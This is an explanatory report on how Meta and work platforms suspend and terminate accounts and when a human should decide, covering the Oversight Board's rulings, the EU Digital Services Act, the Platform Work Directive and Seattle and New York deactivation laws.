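# When platforms need human involvement to suspend or terminate accounts

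## How platforms suspend and terminate accounts

Online platforms enforce their rules by acting on individual posts and on the accounts behind them. A suspension removes an account or blocks its use for a limited time, while a termination closes it permanently. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram, Threads and WhatsApp, calls this "disabling" an account, and work platforms such as ride-hailing and delivery apps call it "deactivation". On the largest platforms, software now finds much of the rule-breaking and imposes many of the penalties, which raises the question of when a person should be involved in the most serious ones.

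### From a label to a closed account

A platform that objects to a post has several options that leave the account open. It can add a label, which has little effect on the author beyond perhaps some lost credibility. It can demote the post so that fewer people see it, often without the author noticing. It can also remove the post, or switch off a single feature such as live broadcasting or advertising. Some measures are specific to groups and Pages (public profiles for businesses, organisations and well-known people). Under Meta's *Restricting accounts* (2024), a public rule page, Meta may stop recommending them to users, cut a Page's income from its posts, or require a group's administrator to approve each post.

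Suspension goes further because it blocks everything the user might want to post, including things that break no rule. A terminated user also loses their archive, contacts and followers, and sometimes an income. In Denver7's *Meta promised more transparency after Oversight Board criticism*, an investigation by a Colorado television station, a woman said she had at one time earned more than $5,000 a month through social media, before Meta disabled her account. Meta also prohibits people from opening a new account after a ban. A journalist who had lost several Instagram accounts wrote in HK01's *11月再爆IG、FB停權潮！*, a Hong Kong guide for banned users, that an Instagram ban also closes linked Facebook and Threads accounts.

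### Two routes to termination

Meta closes accounts either through a strike system, in which penalties rise as violations add up, or after a single violation that it judges serious enough. The fullest public description of both routes is *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures*, a June 2026 decision by the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions. It was the Board's first case about the permanent closure of an account.

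On Facebook the strike system works as follows for most violations:

| Strikes | Usual consequence |
|---|---|
| 1 | Warning |
| 2 to 6 | Loss of specific features, such as posting in groups, for a limited time |
| 7 | One day without posting, commenting or creating a Page |
| 8 | Three days without the same |
| 9 | Seven days |
| 10 or more | 30 days |

A user who keeps breaking the rules after that loses the account. More serious violations, such as support for dangerous organisations, can bring extra limits on advertising and live video from the first strike, and Meta told the Board that it counts "severe" strikes towards a separate threshold for closing accounts. Meta does not state either threshold on its pages about restrictions and strikes. The Board also found the published rules inconsistent, since a 30-day restriction may follow five strikes on one page but follows ten on another.

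Several rules limit how many strikes a user accumulates. Under Meta's *Counting strikes* (2025), all strikes expire after one year. Meta doesn't give strikes for most violations in posts more than 90 days old, or for more severe violations in posts more than four years old. If Meta removes several posts at once without notifying the user about each one, it may count them as one strike. The Washington Times (2024) reported that users can also clear a first strike by taking a short training course, except after serious violations such as sexual exploitation.

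Instagram is harsher in that a user may go from warnings to permanent closure without feeling any penalty in between. Meta counts strikes there too, but told the Board that it does not temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for policy violations. It only bars them from going live, for periods that lengthen with the severity of the violation and the account's record. Only users with more than 1,000 followers can go live, and many of them never do. The Board suggested a read-only period as a middle step. Meta does allow long suspensions for public figures. Under its *Restricting accounts by public figures* policy, a politician or celebrity who incites violence during civil unrest can lose the use of an account for up to two years.

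The second route, which the Board calls "one and done", bypasses the count. Meta's standard example is posting child sexual exploitation material. Meta told the Board that genuine threats of physical harm, trade in high-risk drugs and human exploitation can have the same result. It assesses these violations case by case, weighing factors such as "user behavior and recent activity". The Board found that phrase extremely broad.

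The June decision concerned an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. Meta had already barred it from live broadcasting ten times for violations, seven of those times for 30 days, and it was close to the strike threshold but had not crossed it. Two of its posts showed a bullseye over the face of a female journalist. Meta reviewed neither post promptly and acted only after she complained to employees she knew. The first internal review led Meta to remove a different, abusive post. The second found the two threats, and Meta closed the account for those, citing the strike record as further support. The Board agreed with the outcome but objected that Meta had no option between closing the account permanently and letting strikes accumulate. That objection concerns proportionality, meaning whether a sanction is harsher than it needs to be.

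### How a case moves through the system

In February 2026 Meta disabled an Instagram account whose profile picture showed leaders of the Iron Guard, a Romanian fascist organisation of the early twentieth century, and whose name contained a racial slur. The account had posted nothing else. The Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) describes the case and opened it for public comment on 2 December.

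Every case starts with a signal, and here it was reports from two users. Often the signal comes from software instead. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) lists three kinds. Rate limits catch accounts that act faster than a person plausibly would. Matching tools compare text, images, audio and video with material that Meta has already found to break its rules. Classifiers, which are AI models trained to recognise violations, can also catch material that nobody has seen before. (The Digital Services Act, or DSA, is the EU law of 2022 on how online services moderate content and accounts, and it obliges platforms to publish such figures.)

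A classifier typically scores how likely a post or account is to break a given rule. Software acts alone if the score is above a high threshold set by the platform. If the score falls in a middle band, the case joins a queue for human review, and if it is lower, nothing happens. Meta also uses AI to order the queue by severity, how fast a post is spreading, and the likelihood of a violation. The thresholds depend a good deal on the kind of rule. Meta removed 23.8 million pieces of ordinary user content from Facebook in the EU in the first half of 2025, 81% of them by automation. The automated share was over 99% for spam, about 15% for bullying and harassment, and about 11% for violence and incitement.

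In the Romanian case, a human reviewer concluded that the profile picture broke the policy on dangerous organisations. Meta removed the picture, applied a severe strike and a feature limit, and disabled the account. If the user had shared the same image as an ordinary post, Meta would have removed the post as a content violation. It treated the profile picture differently because Meta believes a profile picture indicates what an account is for. The sanction therefore depended on judging the account's purpose from almost no content. Meta referred the case to the Board because it finds such judgements difficult.

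Meta's strike system disables an account once it reaches the threshold number of strikes. People may have reviewed some or none of the posts that earned the strikes, and no one needs to have looked at the account as a whole.

The next step after the sanction is the notice. Meta says it tells users when it removes content or restricts an account, and it lists past violations on a page called Account Status. Many of the more than 750 public comments in the June case came from people who said they had received no explanation or did not understand the one they got. The last step is the appeal, which the owner of the Romanian account did not make. According to HK01, users who can appeal have 180 days to do so and may first have to upload a video selfie and an identity document.

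People can be involved in this sequence in three ways. A person can make the decision before the sanction takes effect, as the reviewer did in the Romanian case; this is a prior human decision. A person can also re-examine the case on appeal, when software may already have closed the account. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) assigns people the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. Finally, people can oversee the system as a whole without looking at every case. They write the rules, set the thresholds, compare the software's decisions with those of experienced reviewers before release, and watch for changes in accuracy afterwards. A platform can combine all three, and Meta does to some extent. The choice among them is partly a legal matter, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone when they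 significantly affect a person.

### Content, fraud and hijacking

What a reviewer can usefully do at any of these points depends on the evidence, which varies with the reason for the ban.

When a platform suspends or terminates an account because of its content, the evidence is the post itself. A second person can read the post, and disagreement is mostly about what it means and whether the rule covers it. Context may settle the question, for instance when a news outlet reproduces a threat to report on it.

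Bans for fraud or fake identity rest mainly on behaviour. Meta says its AI uses profile details, posting patterns and other associated characteristics to detect people impersonating public figures. Meta (2026) told a UK parliamentary committee that it looks at behaviour, not content, when it removes networks of accounts that work together to deceive. A reviewer may find nothing wrong with such an account's posts. To check the ban, the reviewer needs the activity records that the software used. Users usually can't see those records, so they will find it hard to respond to them.

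When a hijacking is suspected, the platform needs to establish who was using the account. The Colorado woman told Denver7 that Meta had emailed her about a login from New York while she was asleep in Denver, then disabled her account within hours for breaking its community standards. The account data she downloaded listed logins from several unfamiliar internet addresses. She and her husband also found signs that someone had uploaded illegal images during what appeared to be an identity check. If her version of events is right, a reviewer who saw only the images would have confirmed the ban, because the images did break the rules. The evidence in her favour was in the login history. A hijacking also calls for a different remedy, since locking the account until its owner can prove their identity stops the intruder without punishing the victim.

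### How many accounts

The largest figures by far concern fake accounts. Meta took action against about 1.1 billion of them on Facebook in the last quarter of 2025, about 12 million a day, and its automated systems found 99.9% of these before any user reported them. The quarterly number has ranged from 687 million in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.4 billion at the end of 2024. In a report under the EU's code on disinformation, Meta (2026) estimated that fake accounts still made up about 5% of Facebook's daily active people at the end of 2025.

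Most of these closures probably harm no genuine user. According to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, Meta detects millions of fake accounts a day, often within minutes of their creation, and many of the accounts it pursues belong to spam campaigns. These totals exclude sign-ups that Meta blocks outright. But Meta's definition of "fake" includes personal profiles made for a business or a pet, so some "fake" accounts belong to real people who meant no harm.

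Other counts are far smaller. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company removed 10.9 million accounts in 2025 for links to scam centres in Southeast Asia and the Middle East. Real people run many such accounts, though hardly as ordinary users. Australia, which barred under-16s from social media in December 2025, offers a clearer case of bans on genuine users. Ammon News' *Meta says it has taken down 756,000 Australian teen accounts* (2026) reports that, by Meta's count, the company had removed 462,000 Instagram and 294,000 Facebook accounts by June 2026 because it suspected they belonged to children under 16. Meta removed these accounts because of the users' suspected age, not their conduct.

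There are far fewer public figures on adults who lose an account over what they posted, or what Meta believes they posted. Denver7 reported that the Oversight Board has called the number of accounts Meta disables each year "staggering". In its June decision, the Board urged platforms to publish the total number of accounts they disable for breaking their rules, with separate figures for strikes and for single violations. It also urged them to name the rule behind each single-violation ban.

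## What has to be weighed before an account is taken away

### How a ban differs from removing a post

A platform can remove a post once it decides that the post broke a rule. Before closing an account, it has to judge what the person has done over months or years, how likely they are to do it again, and whether a milder measure would stop them. One post can be strong evidence on all three questions, but it is rarely enough to settle them.

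A reviewer therefore needs to see more, but in practice the extra material is limited. Meta told the Oversight Board that when users report an account, it considers the profile picture, name, strike history and a limited number of recent posts, which are a small sample for someone who has posted every day for ten years.

A ban also blocks posts that the user has not written yet, most of which would probably have been lawful and within the rules. Courts in many countries are wary of stopping speech before publication, partly because nobody can yet judge its content. Followers also lose the chance to hear from a person they chose to follow.

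Banned users can also lose their contacts, records and income, and some people who commented on the Board's June 2026 case said they could not download what they had posted. Many said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material. These stories are anecdotal and weak evidence of how common such bans are, but they suggest that a ban can come with an accusation the user will badly want to answer.

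Even a short ban can do damage that restoring the account does not undo. On 17 October 2026, during a day of nationwide demonstrations, an automated security system at Meta suspended the Instagram account of the No Kings Coalition, a group opposed to President Trump. According to The Straits Times' *Meta says Claude AI tool triggered No Kings Instagram suspension*, the account was down for about 90 minutes and the organisers remained locked out for longer. They had been using it to promote early voting before the midterm elections on 3 November. By their count, nearly 3,000 events took place in the campaign. Meta apologised and restored the account.

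Some bans do much less harm. A spam account that a program created five minutes ago has no archive, no friends and no owner who will miss it. Removing a single post can do more harm than a one-day suspension if the post is the only footage of an important event. The type of sanction is a rough guide to its severity, which also depends on the account.

### The proportionality test

Courts use proportionality to decide whether a government may restrict a right. The wording varies between legal systems, but the questions are much the same. One important version is in Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty that protects freedom of expression. The treaty binds states, not companies, but Meta has committed to respecting human rights, and the Oversight Board applies the treaty's test to Meta's decisions.

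The first part of the test is whether the rule was clear enough for the user to follow. For accounts, that means both the rule on what people may post and the rule on how many violations, or how serious a violation, will lead to closure. Meta publishes a good deal about what people may post but not its thresholds for closing accounts. The Oversight Board wants platforms to publish these thresholds. If they did, determined rule-breakers would also know how much they could do before losing their accounts, which is presumably one reason Meta keeps its thresholds secret.

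The sanction must then serve a legitimate aim, such as protecting other people from violence or fraud. Platforms can usually name one, but it helps to be specific because the later steps depend on the aim. "Keeping the platform safe" could justify almost any ban. If the aim is "stopping this user from threatening this journalist", a reviewer can ask what would achieve it.

The next factor is suitability, or whether the sanction would work. Banned users may open new accounts or move to other platforms. In the June case, the Board found that the banned man kept posting on platforms Meta does not own, but to a much smaller audience, so the ban did reduce his reach.

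A sanction that works is still unnecessary if a milder measure would have achieved the same aim. Instead of terminating an account, a platform might remove the post, switch off a feature, make the account read-only for a month or suspend it for a year. Whether termination is necessary depends heavily on which of these measures the platform has built. If it has only warnings and termination, reviewers will often conclude, correctly given their options, that termination is necessary.

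Finally, the benefit of the sanction has to justify the harm it does. A ban can fail this test even if nothing milder would work. Suppose someone keeps posting family videos with copyrighted songs in the background, despite several warnings. Closing the account would end the infringements, but it would also destroy 15 years of family records to prevent a fairly small harm.

A platform's rule-writers can settle questions about a rule's clarity and aim in advance for all users, but they can't fully settle whether a sanction is necessary or how much it would harm the user. Those questions depend on how the user reacted to earlier warnings, what the account is for, and what losing it would mean to them. The most severe sanctions therefore need a more careful procedure than milder measures do.

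### What the Digital Services Act requires

In the EU, Article 14(4) of the DSA, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces in full, requires platforms to act in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner" when they enforce their terms. They must have due regard to the rights and interests of everyone involved, including users' freedom of expression and the freedom of the media. "Everyone involved" presumably includes both the person who made a threat and its target. The duty applies to content that is legal but against the platform's terms. Its wording concerns restrictions on information that users provide, so it fits a ban over posts better than a ban for loading pages too fast.

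It is less clear how much a banned user can do with this. Appelman, Quintais and Fahy (2021), in *Using Terms and Conditions to apply Fundamental Rights to Content Moderation*, criticised the draft version as too vague to be effective until courts had interpreted it. They saw a narrow reading, in which platforms had to respect only those fundamental rights that already applied between private parties, which might not be many, and a broad one, in which the law itself made fundamental rights binding between a platform and its users. The narrow reading relied on the draft's reference to "applicable" fundamental rights. The final text omits that word and names specific rights, which seems to favour the broad reading.

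Later scholarship is somewhat more hopeful. A later article of the same title concludes that the final provision could in principle give fundamental rights an indirect effect between platforms and users, meaning that courts would interpret their contract in light of those rights. *meta regulation terms of service as digital order*, a German study, predicts that the provision will turn the weighing of interests into a structured process that others can review. If that is right, a platform that closes an account should be able to show how it weighed the user's interests, and a strike count alone may not be enough.

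Article 23 more specifically requires platforms to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, for a reasonable period and only after a warning. The recitals, explanatory paragraphs that guide the reading of the law, define "manifestly illegal" as evident to a layperson without any substantive analysis. Under the recitals in the text published by the Council of the EU, the warning should also give the reasons for the possible suspension and explain how the user can challenge it. Platforms have a similar duty toward people who keep filing baseless reports or complaints, which matters because some users report others maliciously to get them banned.

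Before suspending anyone under Article 23, the platform must assess the case individually and consider all the relevant circumstances apparent from the information it has. Prighter lists the four that it must always include:

- the absolute number of manifestly illegal items in a given period
- their proportion of everything the user posted in that period
- the gravity of the misuse, including the nature of the illegal content and its consequences
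- the user's intention, where it is possible to identify it

Two accounts can post the same number of illegal items but in very different proportions. If each posts ten illegal items in a month, but one posts 12 items in total and the other 4,000, the illegal share is 83% for the first and 0.25% for the second. The first account apparently exists to post illegal material, while the second may belong to a busy forum or news outlet that makes occasional mistakes.

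Considering violations as a proportion of an account's posts also offers some protection against the platform's errors. If software wrongly flags one post in a thousand, a news outlet that posts 10,000 times a year would collect about ten undeserved strikes a year, assuming that each error counts separately and nobody corrects it. Someone who posts 100 times a year would get about one a decade. On Facebook, ten strikes in a year can bring a 30-day restriction, and Meta's published strike rules do not adjust for how much a person posts.

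The content in an Article 23 case is by definition obviously illegal, so the individual assessment concerns whether the person's conduct as a whole amounts to misuse. EU lawmakers therefore treated judging the user as a separate task from judging each post, even when nobody could reasonably dispute the judgement about each post.

Many bans fall outside Article 23, however, because it covers only the temporary suspension of users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. According to the Council of the EU's text, platforms may still take other measures against misuse, including violations of their own terms, and may be stricter about serious crimes such as child sexual abuse material. A platform that closes an account for a false name, lawful nudity or one grave violation is therefore usually acting under its own terms. Article 14(4) still requires it to act proportionately, but Article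 23 does not guarantee the user a warning or an assessment of the four factors.

### Whether proportionality calls for a person

Neither Article 14(4) nor Article 23 requires a human to make the decision. Article 14 mentions human review only to require that a platform's terms describe it. Emmanuel Vargas Penagos, a legal researcher at Örebro University in Sweden, argues that human involvement may still be crucial when the sanction is severe.

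Vargas Penagos starts his argument from the duty to be proportionate in Article 14(4). When the European Court of Human Rights decides whether a restriction on speech was proportionate, it also considers whether the procedure was fair and what safeguards the affected person had, so fair procedure is part of proportionality. A suitably qualified person may be needed to strike the right balance, and he gives potential suspensions and terminations as an example of where this could apply.

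He presents this as a suggestion about how to read the law. In his account, the DSA's general rule requires human involvement at the appeal stage, and platforms may fully automate decisions in uncontroversial areas. He also sees little value in reviewers who merely approve what the software proposes, so adding a person would not by itself satisfy him.

The weakest part of the argument is the step from requiring a fair procedure to requiring a human one. The judgment that Vargas Penagos cites concerned an injunction against the Turkish newspaper *Cumhuriyet*. Judges had issued it, yet the European court still found a violation, partly because they had given no reasons. Fairness in this sense includes a warning, reasons, a chance to respond, and a decision-maker who can change the outcome. Software can provide the first two, but whether it can provide the others depends on what has to be weighed.

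The table below takes the four factors in Article 23 and adds two that follow from the proportionality test.

| Factor | What software can establish | What may need context or the user's account |
|---|---|---|
| Number | How many violations the platform recorded in a period | Whether each was a real violation, and whether several belong to one incident |
| Proportion | The share of the user's posts that broke the rules | Little, if the count is right |
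| Gravity | Which rule the user broke and how many people saw the post | Whether a threat is serious, and what has happened offline |
| Intention | Whether the user carried on after warnings or tried to avoid detection | Irony, news reporting, an honest mistake or a hijacking |
| Cost to the user | The age of the account, its followers and its earnings on the platform | Whether the user's work depends on it, and whether the timing matters |
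| Milder measures | Which ones exist and how well they worked on similar users | Whether this user would respond to them |

Software is good at assessing number and proportion, often better than a person, who can't read thousands of posts. The last column is harder, but software can assess some of it. For example, a language model can read a user's explanation that someone hijacked the account and compare it with the login records. Often the main obstacle is that nobody has asked the user or the victim for the decisive information they have. A human reviewer who sees only the flagged post lacks that information too.

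After suspending the No Kings account, for example, Meta said that a tool based on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had been opening profiles, posts and hashtags through the account at about four times the normal rate. If so, the system measured the activity correctly but misjudged what it meant. An automated review corrected the error about an hour after the suspension, without needing a person. But The Straits Times also reports that Meta first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting, and changed its explanation the next day. If Meta had asked the coalition to respond on the first day, the organisers would have been responding to the wrong accusation.

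The software also does not seem to have factored in how much harm a mistake would do on a day of protests. The Board said that Meta should have placed the account in its cross-check programme, which gives selected accounts extra review before they are penalised. This would probably have prevented the error, according to The National's *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (2026). Through such a programme, Meta judges proportionality in advance by identifying accounts whose wrongful removal would be especially harmful and taking more care with them. But this depends on Meta knowing which accounts those are. A small trader whose whole income comes through Instagram may have as much at stake as a national campaign, but Meta is much less likely to notice the trader.

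In some cases everyone knows the facts, but it is hard to decide how much each should count, such as when a user with a valuable archive keeps harassing someone. The best reasons for involving a person are that they can make an exception when a rule didn't anticipate the situation, and can be held responsible for it. It is far from obvious that a person would also be more consistent than software. My reading of the argument would be easier to test if platforms disclosed how often reviewers depart from the software's proposal in such cases.

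### The Oversight Board's rulings on accounts

The Board's rulings are the best public record of how this weighing works in real cases. The earliest, from 2021, concerns Donald Trump. On 6 January 2021, while a crowd was attacking the US Capitol, Facebook removed two of his posts and blocked him from posting for 24 hours. The next day it extended the block indefinitely. In May the Board upheld the restriction but rejected the indefinite suspension, because Facebook's rules contained no such penalty and no criteria for ending it. It gave the company six months to choose a proportionate penalty. Facebook settled on two years and wrote a policy for public figures during civil unrest. Meta's long suspensions for politicians and celebrities began with that policy.

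The company's most senior executives made the decision about Trump under intense public scrutiny, so his case had about as much human involvement as any user could hope for. The Board found that they lacked a standard for how long a suspension should last and what would end it.

On 4 June 2026, the Oversight Board published its decision on whether Meta could permanently close an account with more than 70,000 followers that had posted two bullseye images of a journalist. Meta had referred five posts to the Board, which its page on the case dates between December 2024 and July 2025. One of the bullseye posts also compared the country's political elite to autocrats, while the other contained nothing intelligible except the threat. In a third post, the account holder used a sexual slur against the same journalist. Meta also closed other accounts of his, two of which had targeted her.

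The Board first asked whether the threats were real. It has allowed figurative threats in political speech before, including a slogan of Iranian protesters, but it found no sign that these threats were figurative. It then considered whether the public had an interest in seeing the posts. The comparison with autocrats was political opinion, but the bullseye was unrelated to that opinion, and the man was neither a politician nor a public figure. The Board recalled that even in the Trump case it had warned against using a speaker's newsworthiness as a reason to leave prohibited threats online. It counted the man's large following against him because it raised the chance that someone would act on the threat.

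The Board concluded that closing the account was necessary because it was the least intrusive way to keep the journalist safe. It relied mainly on the seriousness of the threats. The account holder's strike history was relevant but not decisive. He had broken the rules many times in the previous year, and neither warnings nor penalties had changed his behaviour.

That second point is weaker than it looks, because Meta had never tried to stop him from posting for a month. Apart from giving warnings and removing posts, it had only banned him from live broadcasting, ten times, and the Board doubts that such bans do much about violations in ordinary posts. His record therefore shows that he ignored a penalty that hardly affected him, but not how he would have reacted to a stronger one. The outcome is probably still right, because a credible threat to someone's life can justify closing an account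 without any record of violations. The objection would matter a good deal in a case with the same record but less serious violations.

Meta's delay in reviewing the threats made things worse for both sides. The journalist remained in danger, and as the Oversight Board points out, someone without her contacts at the company would have had no recourse. Meta acted on several of the man's violations only during the final review of his account, and earlier penalties might have given him more opportunities to understand what he was doing wrong and change his behaviour. Warnings and gradual penalties can only work if the platform notices violations when they happen.

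The case also bears on what a reviewer needs to know. The journalist told the Board that the man had a history of violence, had stalked her offline, and had prompted a wave of threats from his followers. This supported the finding that the threats were credible. Meta may not have known this when the posts appeared, but the Board notes that it could have asked her after she complained. Meta had referred the case to the Board, and the man made no statement. Meta's first internal review missed the threats, and the Board thinks a lack of specific guidance may explain why Meta failed at various points to act on them.

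It therefore calls on Meta to write a framework for these decisions, but acknowledges that this is difficult. If the guidance is too detailed, reviewers will apply it mechanically and overlook signs of danger, but if it is too loose, two reviewers may reach different results on the same facts.

Where there are mitigating factors, the Board suggests a long suspension with a fixed end as an option between permanent closure and letting strikes accumulate. Meta already uses similar suspensions for public figures during unrest. This could protect the person at risk and still give the user a way back. SMEX, a digital rights group, adds that Meta does not tell users in its Transparency Center that Instagram has no timed suspensions for repeated violations. Until Meta makes long suspensions available in these cases, a reviewer who finds closure too harsh for a grave threat must either close the account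 anyway or use penalties that may not protect the victim. Because the case was a pilot, the Board issued general principles for the industry and made no formal recommendations to Meta.

The case the Oversight Board announced on 2 December 2026 offers unusually little evidence of the user's intention beyond the profile itself, because the account had posted nothing except a profile picture of Iron Guard leaders. The Board reports that the account's name contained a racial slur and referred to Jewish people, and that its description contained two lightning emojis. Meta says it sometimes disables an account over a single element, such as the name or picture, but for slurs in a name it looks for broader context that shows an intent to break the rules.

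The other factors give little guidance here. The account has no ordinary posts, so number and proportion mean almost nothing. The user also seems to have lost little, because the account had no archive. But the same approach could apply to someone who has used an account for ten years and then changes the picture, or to a history teacher who displays a photograph of the same men for a different reason. The Board has asked the public how much context and discretion should count in such cases, and it will again have to decide without an appeal from the user. A milder option would have been to remove the picture and lock the account until the owner chose a new name. Nobody has asked what the owner meant to do with the account, so it is unclear whether that would have been enough.

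## The case for a person deciding before the account is closed

A person who decides before a ban takes effect can consider what the user meant and whether a milder penalty would be enough. Supporters of requiring such a decision want platforms to settle those questions while the user still has the account. They have had the most success with work platforms, where losing an account means losing a job.

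### Why a later correction may come too late

De Stefano (2026), in *Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026*, a commentary on a new labour treaty, writes that workers who lose an account lose their income and access to clients at once, and that their accumulated ratings and much of what they invested in the job become useless. Restoring the account restarts the income but doesn't by itself repay the missing weeks. A courier who earns €400 a week and wins an appeal after two weeks is still €800 short, and may have had rent due in the meantime.

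In ERR News' *How will the incoming platform work law affect workers' security?* (2026), Estonia's economy minister, Erkki Keldo, said that "a situation cannot arise where an algorithm takes away a person's livelihood". The same article shows that some workers have more to lose than others. About 70% of Estonia's platform workers also have a salaried job, according to the researcher Kaire Holts. But nearly 14,000 of the roughly 55,000 people who work through a platform each week do so for at least 50 hours.

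Supporters also point out that appeals can correct only the bans that users contest. Suppose 30% of wrongly banned users appeal and reviewers side with 80% of them. The platform then corrects only 24% of its wrongful bans. Human review before a ban covers everyone, including people who don't understand the notice or are afraid to complain. In this example, it does better than the appeal system if the reviewer stops more than 24% of wrongful bans. That may be harder than it seems, because the reviewer decides without the user's side of the story, which an appeal normally supplies, and people tend to accept what software proposes.

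The remaining argument is that a person should be responsible for the decision. A manager who dismisses someone can be asked for a reason and can face consequences for a bad one, whereas software faces none. This argument doesn't depend on people making fewer mistakes than software, so better AI would not refute it, but it also will not persuade anyone who cares only about the number of errors.

### What the Platform Work Directive requires

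EU lawmakers accepted this case for platform workers. Article 10(5) of *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, requires a human being to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. The rule has no exception for obvious or urgent cases, and it protects self-employed people as well as employees if a platform organises their work, as ride-hailing and delivery apps do.

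The rule also covers restrictions short of suspension. The recitals of the European Union's *Directive on improving working conditions in platform work* (2024) define a restriction as any limit on a person's ability to work through the account, including limits on access to assignments. So a person must make the decision even when the penalty is that an app stops offering a courier orders for a weekend.

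The recitals also explain why the drafters went beyond the GDPR. When software alone makes a significant decision, the GDPR gives the person affected at least the right to obtain human intervention afterwards, give their view and contest the outcome. The drafters thought decisions about a worker's account had such serious effects that a human should always make them, rather than step in only after a complaint.

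The directive is less exact about who this person must be. Article 10(2) requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee their automated systems and evaluate the effects of individual decisions. These overseers need the competence, training and authority to do the job, including authority to override the software, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing it. But Article 10(5) sets no qualifications or protection for the person who decides on a particular account. A national law could easily fill this gap by applying the same conditions to both roles. Otherwise a platform might give its overseers real independence and leave the bans to junior staff with a target of 50 cases an hour. Dutch courts have already had to consider whether such a person really makes the decision, in GDPR cases brought by Uber and Ola drivers.

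Article 11 requires the platform to give the worker written reasons no later than the day the ban takes effect. The platform must also provide a contact person with whom the worker can discuss the facts, and that person must have competence, training and authority. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to send a precise and well-supported written reply. The article is headed "Human review", but its paragraph on reviews does not specify who must carry them out.

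If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay adequate compensation. This partly addresses the complaint that later correction does not repay lost income. However, the deadlines are inconsistent. The platform must correct an unlawful decision within two weeks of taking it, but has two weeks from the worker's request to reply. A courier who complains ten days after the decision could receive a reply on day 24, although the platform should have corrected the error by day 14.

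A bigger gap is that Articles 10 and 11 do not require the platform to hear the worker before it decides. The platform may give its reasons on the day it closes the account, and the worker speaks with the contact person afterwards. National dismissal procedures still apply and may require a hearing, but they often do not cover self-employed workers. The human decision-maker may therefore have only the software's file to rely on.

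Article 11 also excludes some self-employed workers, those who count as "business users" under a 2019 EU regulation because they sell goods or services to consumers through a platform. They keep the right to a human decision under Article 10(5), but the 2019 regulation governs the reasons they are given and how their complaints are handled. Data protection authorities enforce both articles as far as they concern personal data, and can impose fines up to the GDPR's higher limit of €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

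### Which countries met the deadline

A directive binds governments, so a courier usually can't rely on it against a private company until a national law puts it into effect. The deadline for those laws was 2 December 2026. Four of the 27 member states (Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia) met it, according to a count by the news site EUobserver reported in 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026).

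Other counts differ slightly. In late November, Human Rights Watch's *EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections* (2026) listed Italy, Slovakia and Estonia, but not Lithuania. Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026), a legal briefing dated 27 October, found that no country had yet fully transposed the directive. Late legislation probably explains most of the difference, though the three sources may also have used different standards for what counts as transposed.

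Around ten more countries had finished consultations or published plans, according to 444, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of the directive. Malta and Cyprus already had laws on the employment status of platform workers, but such laws do not necessarily entitle workers to a human decision. Eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft by late November, and Human Rights Watch reports that France's labour minister admitted the country would be late. The European Commission can take late governments to the EU's Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 over a different directive. A Commission spokesperson quoted in Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) said only that the Commission was monitoring progress and would act when necessary.

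Estonia's draft law shows how the rule might weaken when it is written into national law. A ministry adviser described the draft to a business newspaper in July 2026, as reported in Delovye Vedomosti's *Платформы довольны* (2026). A person would have to take part in decisions to dismiss workers, block their accounts or limit their payments, and if no one did, the worker could demand a review. The adviser may only have been speaking loosely, but a person can take part in a decision without making it, so a law with that wording would let a platform comply by having someone approve the software's proposals. The ride-hailing company Bolt and the delivery company Wolt were both content with the draft, Bolt chiefly because its drivers would remain independent contractors.

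### Rules for work platforms elsewhere

Seattle's law focuses on the grounds for deactivation. Its ordinance for app-based workers, which took effect in January 2025, covers couriers and personal shoppers but not ride-hailing drivers. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, set out the main provisions in *Uber Technologies, Inc. v. City of Seattle* (March 2026). Companies must give workers a written deactivation policy that is reasonably related to safe and efficient operations. They may not deactivate anyone solely because of a number derived from customers' ratings. Workers also have a right to challenge unwarranted deactivations. The city wrote these rules because it found that companies' growing reliance on algorithms led to arbitrary evaluations.

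Uber and Instacart challenged the ordinance's rules about the written policy, not its ban on unwarranted deactivations. They argued that these rules forced them to speak, in violation of the First Amendment, and were too vague. The court refused to block the ordinance, holding that it regulated conduct and not protected speech. On 29 October 2026 the court withdrew that holding. Morse reports in *9th Circ. Drops Speech Holding In Seattle Gig Worker Ruling* (2026) that the court now assumes the law involves speech but still upholds it. The dispute has settled little about human decisions, because the contested clauses govern what the policy contains and not who applies it. Workers have begun to use the ordinance, and in June a former DoorDash driver filed a proposed class action over sudden deactivations, as Adlin reported in *DoorDash Sued For Kicking Off Seattle Drivers Without Notice* (2026).

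New York City's Local Law 34, due to take effect in January 2027, goes further by requiring delivery companies to have just cause or a genuine economic reason to deactivate a courier. Streetsblog NYC's *Mamdani Administration Battling Yet Another Suit By Delivery Apps Fighting Worker Protections* (2026) reports that workers will also get 120 days' notice of a permanent ban, gradual penalties before it and an independent appeal. Uber, Instacart and Amazon sued in October to stop the law. They argue that giving detailed reasons would help fraudsters avoid detection, and Instacart warns that even a few details could let a worker identify the customer who complained. Instacart's concern deserves some weight, since the worker usually has the home address of a customer who reports harassment. It supports leaving out identifying details, but it is hardly a reason not to have a person weigh the complaint.

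The city's similar law for Uber and Lyft drivers has been on hold since July, when a federal judge blocked it a week before it was due to start because the companies could probably show that it seriously interfered with their contracts, according to Infobae's *Uber, Amazon e Instacart demandaron a Nueva York para frenar la ley* (2026). Unions have asked an appeal court to revive it.

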